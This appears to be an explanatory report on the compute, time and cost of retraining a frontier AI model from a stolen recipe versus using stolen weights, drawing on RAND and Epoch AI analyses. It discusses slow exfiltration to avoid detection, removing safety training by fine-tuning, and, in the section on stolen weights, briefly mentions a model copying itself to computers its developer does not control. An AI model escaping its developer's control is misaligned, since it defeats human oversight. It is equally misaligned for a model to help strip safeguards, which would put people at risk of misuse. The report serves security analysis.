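# How long it would take, and how much hardware, to retrain a frontier AI model from a known recipe

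## What does a rival have when it has the recipe but not the weights?

A frontier AI model is a large neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend hundreds of millions of dollars building one and sell access to it over the internet, while keeping the model itself on servers they control. The most obvious thing to steal is the weights, the numbers the network learned in training, which make up the model together with the code that runs them. A thief could also take the recipe, meaning the architecture, data mix, settings and schedule used in training. A developer can secure its weights well and still lose the recipe through an employee who changes jobs, a copied document or a code repository. A rival with only the recipe,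 which could be any organisation or state that wants an equivalent model, would have to train its own. The time and hardware this takes determine how much protection securing the weights still gives.

### How developers make a model

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. A layer that connects 1,024 units to 4,096 others has 1,024 × 4,096 weights, about 4.2 million. The original 2017 version of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had 213 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion.

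The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of building a model into stages. Developers first collect text and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a standard format. In pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage, the network learns from this material to predict text. When a prediction is inaccurate, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

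Post-training turns the pretrained network into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward automatically. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so, unlike with pretraining, they can't tell from a plan how long this stage will take. Since early 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more of the gains in capability have come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and fewer from larger pretraining runs.

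### How to measure a training run

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokeniser might split "retraining" into two tokens, "re" and "training". DeepSeek (2024) trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP. *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, gives a rule of thumb for estimating this total. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network processes a token, which makes two FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more, so the total is about six FLOP per parameter per token.

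DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For this model, the rule should count only the 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters that are active for any one token. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion training tokens gives about 3.3e24 (3.3 × 10^24) FLOP.

Developers pay for chip time by the GPU-hour, which is one accelerator chip used for one hour. A cluster of 2,048 chips uses 49,152 GPU-hours in a day. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, of which 2.664 million went to pretraining and 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts. Post-training took only 5,000, less than 0.2% of the total. That share is a poor guide to 2026 models, because much recent progress has come from post-training.

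No chip runs at peak speed throughout a training run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, and Epoch AI says it is usually 30 to 50% in large runs. In its example, an OpenAI image model took about 2,500 days of chip time to train on a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. That would be 2.7e22 FLOP at full speed, or 8.1e21 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 30%.

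Rivals own different chips, so analysts convert fleets into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does this by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses chip specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from them. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, so a utilisation figure means little unless it is clear which peak it refers to.

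Closed developers seldom publish the inputs to these calculations, and the published totals for their models are often estimates. Epoch AI has 90% confidence that a figure it grades "confident" is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. It grades its GPT-4 figure "speculative". An error in the total changes the estimate of how long a rival would need on a given number of chips by the same factor.

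### What a recipe contains and what it leaves out

DeepSeek's technical report is a good example of a careful written recipe for a large training run, although nobody needs to retrain this model because DeepSeek also published the weights. The report describes the architecture down to its equations, the cluster and the methods for spreading work across it, the number formats, the construction of the data, the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses rather than ones the network learns) and the post-training steps.

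An engineer could explain some parts of a recipe to a competitor in a short conversation. One example is DeepSeek's method for balancing a mixture-of-experts model, which trains badly when a few experts receive most of the tokens. The usual fix is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number used only to choose which experts receive each token. After every training step, the training software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones by a fixed amount.

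A rival that has read the DeepSeek-V3 report would still have to build the training software. DeepSeek wrote its own system for overlapping computation with communication between chips, and it attributes much of the training run's low cost to work of this kind. The report explains what the system does, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of security mechanisms built into AI chips, noted in June 2025 that the software stack behind DeepSeek-V3 was not public.

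The data are also missing. The report describes in roughly a page how DeepSeek built a corpus of 14.8 trillion tokens. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that finding or creating datasets that effectively improve a model is a major element of cutting-edge work. A rival who knows what proportion of a model's training data was code or mathematics still has to find that material, and may well end up with worse data in the same categories. DeepSeek also names its reinforcement learning algorithm, but to use it a rival needs thousands of tasks and a reliable way to score the answers.

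Recipes can also depend on other models. DeepSeek used distillation, training one model on another's outputs, to pass on reasoning ability from its R1 series to DeepSeek-V3. To repeat that step, a rival needs R1 or a substitute. For minor details missing from the DeepSeek-V3 report, DeepSeek refers readers to the settings of its previous model, DeepSeek-V2.

Finally, a document of this kind leaves out most of the team's experience, including what the engineers tried and dropped. DeepSeek reports ablation studies, which remove or change one component to measure its effect, for only some of its choices. It is harder to say how much of a team's skill anyone could write down.

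DeepSeek publishes much more than closed developers do. OpenAI, for example, had not published the architecture or training process of its o1 and o3 models by June 2025. A leak from inside such a company could contain less detail than DeepSeek's report or more. A departing researcher might take a handful of ideas, while an intruder in the code repository might copy the whole training system. The rival's remaining work therefore depends heavily on how much of the recipe it has.

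### How weights and recipes differ as things to protect

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the fullest treatment of the difference between having the recipe and having the weights. It extends RAND's earlier work on protecting weights to algorithmic insights, which it defines as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers working code as well as ideas, but excludes computing power, raw datasets and weights. A training recipe is one of the paper's examples.

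Weights are one or more files that a developer can keep in a few places. At the second of RAND's five security levels for weights, they are stored only on servers, never on laptops. But in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards the fifth level, said that some researchers still had weights on their own machines, though she expected developers to end this.

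The same recipe can exist as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and a thief needs only one of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to pass on some insights. They list 44 ways of obtaining insights without permission, six of which are not on the list for weights. These six include coaxing information out of staff, recruiting or exploiting former employees, and reading over someone's shoulder. Thiergart mentions a 2024 case in which an engineer left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

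The RAND findings rest partly on the judgement of 20 experts, most of them from security engineering, security management and related fields. Only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group is a good source on how recipes leak but a weaker one on what a recipient could do with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to quantify the damage from a theft.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen insight gives a lasting advantage because it can be applied to one generation of models after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's ratings of outputs. Someone who had stolen it before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. In this respect, they argue, some insights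 are worth more than any single model.

A stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief who lacks these could sell it to someone who has them. Using stolen weights takes far less, and the weights also reveal part of the recipe, because anyone who holds them can study some of the innovations that went into the model. Isolating the weights therefore also prevents a thief from learning about the recipe this way.

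### What isolation still buys

RAND's framework allows a developer to protect its weights and its insights unequally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it reasonable to aim for level four on weights and level two on insights if the company thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Level four should withstand the routine operations of leading intelligence agencies, which RAND compares to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. Level two should withstand roughly one capable hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000. An intelligence agency that attacked such a company would probably fail to get the weights but could well get the recipe. If so, the value of the expensive protection for the weights would depend on how much work the agency's government still had to do to train the model.

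The retraining lag is the time from when a rival obtains the recipe to when it has a post-trained model that performs as well as the original. The two models' weights will differ, since a second training run will not reproduce the same ones. During the lag, the rival has to fill the gaps in the recipe, obtain chips and a place to run them, get the training software working and carry out the training run. Some of these tasks can overlap, so the lag is usually shorter than their combined duration. For instance, a rival can collect data while it waits for chips.

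Isolating the weights delays a rival by at most the time it needs to retrain the model, minus the short time a thief would need to put stolen weights to use. The delay is shorter if the rival has a quicker route, such as distillation, which lets it train on the outputs of a model it can reach only as a customer, or independent research, if it was already close. Isolation can keep the capability from a rival that cannot afford the training run at all, but this barrier weakens over time because the cost of reproducing a demonstrated capability tends to fall (Sytsma 2026, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*).

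Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used. A rival with an identical cluster, the same data and working training code would need the same time, provided that nothing went wrong. DeepSeek reported an unusually smooth run, with no need to go back to an earlier saved state. A rival with only the technical report would first have to obtain or build the cluster, data and code.

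## How soon can stolen weights be put to use?

Before a thief can use a stolen model, it has to copy a very large file out of the developer's network, get software that can run the model, and find chips with enough memory. If it wants help with something the developer trained the model to refuse, it also has to undo that training. If the thief has the developer's code for running the model, the remaining work takes hours or days once the file has arrived, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are nearly right that a thief can use stolen weights immediately. A thief with the weights but no code or documentation could be stuck for much longer, and nobody has a good estimate of how long.

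### What a thief skips

A model's weights are the product of everything a developer puts into training, including chips, data and improvements to the algorithms. RAND (2024) argued for protecting them after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough chips for inference (running the trained model to produce output), which RAND estimated cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 processed in training.

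RAND also considered weights easier to protect than the other parts of a model. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many of the developer's staff need to know it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer does not control them exclusively. Staff who work with the weights seldom need to copy the whole file, and a developer can require them to use an interface that prevents copying.

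Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, put the thief's savings at hundreds of millions of dollars at least, and probably much more, because published training costs leave out staff and infrastructure (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The thief still needs some chips, some skill in machine learning, and the model's architecture, which it can't always work out in full from the weights. Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

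There are few real thefts to check this against. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. The clear case is Meta's first Llama model, which leaked in 2023, but Nevo pointed out that Meta was giving it to almost anyone who asked and intended to release it anyway. Models with published weights provide better evidence on speed, because outside companies have to get an unfamiliar model running from a downloaded file. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a very large model with an unusual design, and several companies described how they got it running.

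### Copying the file

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits that store each one. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each takes up about 1.5 terabytes, a realistic size for a large model in 2026. NVIDIA (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.65 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but Moonshot stores its weights in a 4-bit format, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes.

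Copying 1.5 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three hours and twenty minutes. An intruder who wants to avoid notice would have to go more slowly, and RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, considers restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres the main difficulty in reaching the third of RAND's five security levels for weights. Research has found that attackers could compress weights for transfer.

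Dean's figure for a theft of weights is 2 terabytes in a month. Spread evenly over 30 days, that is about 6 megabits per second, roughly the rate of a high-definition video stream. The attackers who broke into government and company networks through software from SolarWinds, a maker of network management tools, had undetected access for much longer, about 14 months, according to Nevo.

Dean compares those 2 terabytes with 1 kilobyte a month for algorithmic secrets, and says that stealing the secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth. The figures give a factor of two billion, but the error doesn't affect Dean's argument that secrets are much harder to keep from leaking. Dean also estimates that around 1,000 employees at a leading company have fairly broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

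The kilobyte, about enough for a few paragraphs of text, stands for a tenth of the most valuable 10 kilobytes of information that a company produced in the past month. A full training recipe, with training code and internal documents, would be far larger. If it came to 2 megabytes, the weights would be a million times larger, which happens to be the ratio Dean gives.

A recipe can therefore be stolen in an afternoon, while a cautious thief might spend weeks copying the weights. The time saved by taking the recipe matters little if training then takes months.

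### Getting the model to run

A weight file can't be used without inference code, the program that applies the numbers to text in the right order. The hardest case for a thief is an unreleased model about which nothing is public. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, an online forum discussion, covers this case.

One participant thought a thief could learn quite a lot from the file alone. It lists the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up each layer) with their sizes and probably their names, and some formats also record details of the architecture. The participant expected that a thief could find a missing activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, by trying the standard ones and comparing test results. This would work only if the model used a standard function, and the same one in every layer. The participant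 doubted that trial and error could recover the whole design of a frontier model, because it has too many tensors.

The weights file of a model like Kimi K3 would reveal only part of its design. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's documentation page, lists 93 layers and 896 experts, and a thief could probably count both from the tensors. But the model uses only 16 of the experts for each token, and the tensor sizes don't show that. They also don't show K3's activation function, an unusual one called SiTU-GLU. Anyone who downloads K3 can look up both details, but someone with an undocumented model would have to guess them or find them in stolen code.

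Another participant guessed that getting a model working from nothing but a list of named tensors could take anywhere from "many person-months" to "millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. At the upper end, the thief would effectively never succeed, since a thousand engineers would need a thousand years to do a million person-years of work. As evidence, the participant cited Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Engineers had a paper describing Gemma and an implementation of it, but the implementation was faulty, and getting the model to work properly took a fair amount of effort. This supports the claim that details matter, but it is weak evidence for the upper end of the range, which is a guess in a forum comment.

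The same participant considered the scenario unrealistic because a thief able to take the weights could very likely take part of the code too. RAND's view that the architecture is harder to secure than the weights supports this. A company that protects its weights better than its code is more likely to lose the code alone than the weights alone.

When the inference code already exists, a model can be put to use the day its weights become available. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Willison found seven providers offering the model that day. Umans AI ran it that day too, and reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it had no advance briefing and used only the public weights and open-source inference software.

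That software took preparation. K3's design broke many of the assumptions built into existing inference programs, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), and LMSYS adapted its software together with Moonshot and NVIDIA. Five days before the release, the developers of another inference program, vLLM (2026), wrote that they had to change the program's core to support prefix caching, which lets a model reuse its work on text it has already processed. Moonshot's engineers wrote an implementation for them. A thief would get no such help, so the K3 release is a fair comparison for someone who has stolen both the weights and working inference code, but it greatly understates the difficulty for someone who has only the weights.

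Even with documentation, outside companies make mistakes when running a model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and other companies' versions of its open-weight models, and Moonshot published a set of tests to catch them. If the developer already offers the stolen model to the public, a thief could look for similar faults by sending the same questions to the developer's service and comparing the answers. If the model is unreleased, the thief would have nothing to compare against and might mistake a bug in its own code for a weakness in the model.

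### Finding chips to run it

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 20.7 terabytes in all, enough to hold the 1.5-terabyte model 13 times. The two previous generations, the GB300 NVL72 and the GB200 NVL72, would also hold it several times.

| Hardware | GPU memory (terabytes) | Whole copies of a 1.5-terabyte model |
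|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300 GPUs | 2.3 | 1 |
| 32 H100 GPUs | 2.6 | 1 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 13.4 | 8 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 20 | 13 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack (72 GPUs) | 20.7 | 13 |

These counts are upper limits, because the chips also need memory for the text the model is working on. vLLM's deployment guide *Kimi K3* lists a minimum of eight GB300 GPUs for that model and recommends several machines for a service with many users. Moonshot itself recommends a system with at least 64 accelerators, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

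A thief wouldn't need the newest chips. The day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 rented H100s, a chip that vLLM's guidance for the model did not list. The hardware cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack sells this kind of service and reports only one run, and the eleven minutes don't include writing the inference code. Still, at that price, almost any company and many individuals could afford to run a model of this size for a few days.

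Retraining a model takes far more hardware than running it. Suppose the 1.5-terabyte model took 5e26 FLOP to train, which is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. A Vera Rubin rack has a peak speed of 288 quadrillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, finishing the run in 100 days would take about 500 racks, or 36,000 GPUs. It would take roughly 145,000 H100s, which are each about a quarter as fast. Training in an 8-bit format could cut the number of racks by up to a factor of about four, to roughly 125.

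Willison reports that most providers matched Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens for K3. That is 1.5 cents per thousand, three times the upper end of RAND's earlier estimate for inference, though it includes any margin the providers make. Running a stolen model for a small group of users is still cheap, but a thief that wanted to serve millions of people would need many more racks.

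### Removing the safety training

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons. They also monitor customers' use and can block accounts, but neither measure works against a thief that runs the model on its own chips. The refusals are part of the weights, so the thief has to remove them with fine-tuning, a short period of further training on selected examples. Nevo said that experience with the leaked Llama model had shown that safety training is not effective against someone who has the weights.

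Fine-tuning takes more computation than answering questions but far less than training a model from scratch. DeepSeek-V3's post-training, which covered much more than safety, used 5,000 GPU-hours, enough for about a day on 200 chips. The software for further training can also be available early. LMSYS supported reinforcement learning on K3 from the day of its release, though it had Moonshot's cooperation.

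### What stolen weights are good for

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post he describes as hastily written, Dave Banerjee does not expect a thief to make money by selling access to the model. He argues that a state such as Russia has too few GPUs to match OpenAI's prices, and that if the stolen model was unreleased, the developer could release it and undercut the thief. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts it because openly available models may be only a couple of months behind. Moonshot's own test results for K3 give this some support. K3 matched Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models, on a test of command-line work, and scored about ten points below Claude Fable 5 on a difficult exam called HLE when neither model had tools.

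Banerjee also expects a thief to learn little about how to build the next model, because weights reveal the architecture but not much else about how the developer trained them. The exception would be if the developer had trained the model on internal documents, since the thief could then question the model about them. A reader replied that current models are unlikely to have been trained on such documents, but that a thief might work out some of the training data from the weights. Neither gives evidence of how much a thief could recover. Banerjee and one of the forum participants both think that an attacker good enough to get the weights has probably taken other secrets too, which Banerjee expects to include many of the algorithmic ones.

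On the other side, Banerjee lists misuse, such as mass surveillance or weapons development, and early access to a model the developer has not released. He gives the example of an internal model that makes AI research five times faster. A country behind in AI could steal it and speed up its own research by the same factor. He also mentions activists who might publish the weights on principle, and a model that might copy itself to computers its developer does not control.

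How long stolen weights stay valuable depends on how the thief intends to use them. In the interview with Rodriguez, Nevo agreed that a stolen model loses value in economic competition between countries as newer models appear, though he thought the theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He did not think a better model's arrival would matter for misuse, since a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so a few months later.

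A thief can also keep the stolen model useful for longer by training it further on newer data or on tasks the thief cares about, without repeating the pretraining run. Doing this well requires good data, reliable ways of scoring answers and more chips than inference does. Further training also won't turn the model into the larger one the developer may already be building. To get the next model as well, the thief would have to steal again or learn to train its own. Banerjee suspects it might get only one chance to steal, because the developer would tighten its security after the first theft.

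## How much computation and money does the final training run take?

A rival with the recipe still has to carry out the final run, the pretraining and post-training that produce the released model. For a model on the scale of xAI's Grok 4, an efficient run takes roughly 400 million hours of H100 time, which would cost between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion to rent. The cost could be several times higher if the software kept the chips less busy, or if much of the run were reinforcement learning. By comparison, chips that can run a stolen model of 1.5 terabytes rent for about $1,500 a day.

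All of these figures start from an estimate of the total FLOP. A rival with a full recipe can calculate that total from the number of parameters and tokens. Outsiders estimating the size of a closed model's run often lack these numbers, so they work from the developer's chips and training time, or from the model's test scores.

### Counting from parameters and tokens

Written as a formula, Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the total is:

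FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from three calculations in every layer, each taking two FLOP per weight. In the forward pass, which processes the token, the chip multiplies each weight by one of the layer's inputs and adds the result to a running total. A layer with 4.2 million weights therefore takes 8.4 million FLOP in this pass.

After the network makes its prediction, the software works backwards from the error, one layer at a time. For each weight, it calculates how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly, which takes one multiplication, and adds the result to a running total over many tokens. It also calculates how much the error would change if each of the layer's inputs changed slightly, because the previous layer produced those inputs and its weights need correcting too. This takes another multiplication and addition per weight. The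 backward pass therefore takes four FLOP per weight, and the prediction and backward pass together take six, or about 25 million per token for this layer.

The same ratio appears in *KITE* (2026), a paper on enlarging language models. Its reference model needs about 3.9 billion FLOP per token in the forward pass, counting a multiplication and an addition as two. Forward passes alone would take 1.7e21 FLOP for 443 billion tokens, and the paper's total for the run is three times that, 5.2e21. This total is also calculated, not measured. *Limite 1B* (2026), a paper on a small language model, uses the formula and describes its result as "an estimate, not a measured total".

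The formula gives about 3.3e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Epoch AI calculates 3.8e25 FLOP from the parameter count and dataset size. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters to process every token because it is not a mixture-of-experts model, so each token takes 2.4 trillion FLOP. Dividing the total by that figure gives 15.6 trillion tokens, close to DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion. Nearly all of the roughly twelvefold difference in computation between the two runs therefore comes from Llama's larger number of active parameters.

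*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a check on the DeepSeek figure. Its formulas, applied to the network's dimensions, predict 2.9e24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, both 10 to 12% lower than the totals from the standard formula and from DeepSeek's own accounts. The predicted cost is $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's $5.6 million, because the paper assumes a lower price for chip time.

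The formula leaves out some computation, including part of attention, the step in which a transformer compares the tokens in a text with one another. This part involves no weights, and the computation it takes per token grows with the length of the text unless the developer limits how many tokens the network compares. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's current models, the company began training with texts of 4,000 tokens and extended them in stages to a million. Once the texts reached 64,000 tokens, it switched to a form of attention that skips most comparisons.

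The total also excludes work that the developer throws away. DeepSeek-V4's training was less smooth than DeepSeek-V3's. The error sometimes jumped suddenly, and the software then returned to a slightly earlier point and continued in a more stable mode that took about 20% longer. DeepSeek reports that this added negligible overhead to the whole run, but a rival that had the recipe without this fix might lose more.

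A more serious problem with comparing published totals is that they don't always cover the same stages of training. The total for the model in *Limite 1B* includes pretraining, fine-tuning and part of the distillation but excludes reinforcement learning. The total for another model in the same comparison covers only the last trillion tokens.

Several developers of open-weight models publish the figures needed to apply the formula to pretraining. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That took 9.7e24 FLOP, about three times the total for DeepSeek-V3. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and took 2.5e24 FLOP. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens for the model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, or 6.8e24 FLOP. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and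 15.5 trillion tokens for Moonshot's previous model, or 3.0e24 FLOP.

Kimi K3's training computation is harder to estimate. Moonshot AI says the model has 104 billion active parameters, but NVIDIA's page for it lists the size of the training data as undisclosed. If Moonshot used between 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for Kimi K2, and 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, pretraining took between 1e25 and 2e25 FLOP. That range is a guess, since there is no evidence that Moonshot used either amount for Kimi K3. Even 2e25 FLOP would be about one twenty-fifth of the computation Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

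### Counting from chips and time

An outsider who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can calculate the total without knowing anything about the model:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four. For DeepSeek-V3 it can be calculated by rearranging the formula, because DeepSeek published both the GPU-hours and the numbers needed to work out the FLOP. The 2.788 million GPU-hours amount to about 10 billion chip-seconds. DeepSeek's H800 chips have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and slower connections between chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter, put that peak at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed the chips would have done 9.9e24 FLOP. The model needed 3.3e24, so utilisation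 was 33%. The 3.3e24 covers only the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, so it is fairer to leave out the hours spent on later stages, which raises utilisation to 35%.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the same chips have a higher peak speed. Each chip averaged about 330 trillion useful operations per second over the whole run. Denain and Wu use an 8-bit peak of 1,513 trillion, which gives a utilisation of 22%. That peak is only about 1.5 times the 16-bit one. If the 8-bit peak is instead twice the 16-bit one, which is the usual ratio, utilisation was 17%.

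*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the training of Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. Dividing the run's 3.8e25 FLOP by that figure gives about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip, or 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Although Meta and DeepSeek used different chips, software and network designs, their chips did useful work at nearly the same rate. Both companies had experienced teams, though, so a rival attempting its first large training run may do worse.

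For GPT-4, analysts had to rely on leaked data, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. That comes to about 57 million GPU-hours on a chip roughly a third as fast as the H100. At full speed, those chips would have done nearly 7e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1e25 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 31%. This is weaker evidence than the other two cases because Epoch AI derived its estimate from the hardware and duration, so it must have assumed a utilisation itself.

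### Inferring the total from test scores

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the model's training computation from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each available benchmark, Epoch plots the scores of models whose training computation it knows against their FLOP. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the points and finds the FLOP at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. Epoch takes the median of the results across benchmarks.

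Developers get better scores from the same computation every year, so including old models would make the estimates too high. Epoch AI therefore fits its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known training FLOP from the data, estimated their FLOP from their scores and compared the estimates with the known totals. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method estimated at 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0e24. Five of the seven estimates were too high.

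DeepSeek-V2 scored well for the amount of computation used to train it. An estimate of computation based on test scores would be about the same for an efficient developer and for one that used more computation to get the same scores. A recipe includes whatever made the original run efficient, so such an estimate could overstate how much computation a rival with the recipe needs.

Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. Their test scores depend on that computation as well as on training. Most leading models now work this way, so their scores are a poor guide to how much computation their training took.

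Compute can sometimes be estimated from what a developer says about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch AI estimated that the run took between 1.1e25 and 1e26 FLOP. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's prices. Both estimates depend on guessing what the developer paid for an hour of chip time.

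### Estimates for individual models

Developers rarely publish the total computation used to train a model. In Epoch AI's list of 33 models that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP, Inflection-2 is the only one whose figure came from the developer's announcement. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, counts the total as disclosed only if the developer states the computation behind the final model across all stages, to at least one significant figure, and describes how it measured or estimated the figure.

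The table uses a looser standard. A figure is "disclosed" if the developer published the inputs to the formula, "estimated" if outsiders worked it out from hardware, test scores or other evidence, and "guessed" if an important input is missing. The disclosed figures for the 2025 and 2026 models cover only pretraining.

| Model | Year | Total FLOP | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | Estimated | Chips and time |
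| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | Disclosed | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3e24 | Disclosed | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4e25 | Estimated | Test scores |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | Estimated | Chips, time and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5e26 | Guessed | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | Estimated | Epoch AI's figure for the largest known run |
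| GPT-5 | 2025 | None available | Guessed | Less pretraining than GPT-4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3.0e24 | Disclosed | Parameters and tokens |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 6.8e24 | Disclosed | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7e24 | Disclosed | Parameters and tokens |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 1e25 to 2e25 | Guessed | Parameters known, tokens assumed |
| Largest closed models | 2026 | 1.3e27 | Guessed | Assumed cluster and utilisation |

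Epoch AI labels its GPT-4 figure "low-precision" in the list and "speculative" elsewhere. It labels its Grok 3 figure "high-precision" because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, said a lot about the hardware and the length of the run.

The calculations below use xAI's Grok 4 as the reference run. Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known run in an overview that includes data from July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's largest run took 5e26 FLOP. According to Transformer, some observers thought it might have reached 1e27, a claim the article calls dubious, while others put it closer to 1e26.

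Each GPT model before GPT-5 took far more computation than the previous one, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI instead used less than it had for GPT-4.5, as Transformer reports. The GPT-4.5 figure of 6.4e25 FLOP is estimated from test scores, so it could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two. The comparison also excludes GPT-5's post-training, which may have been large.

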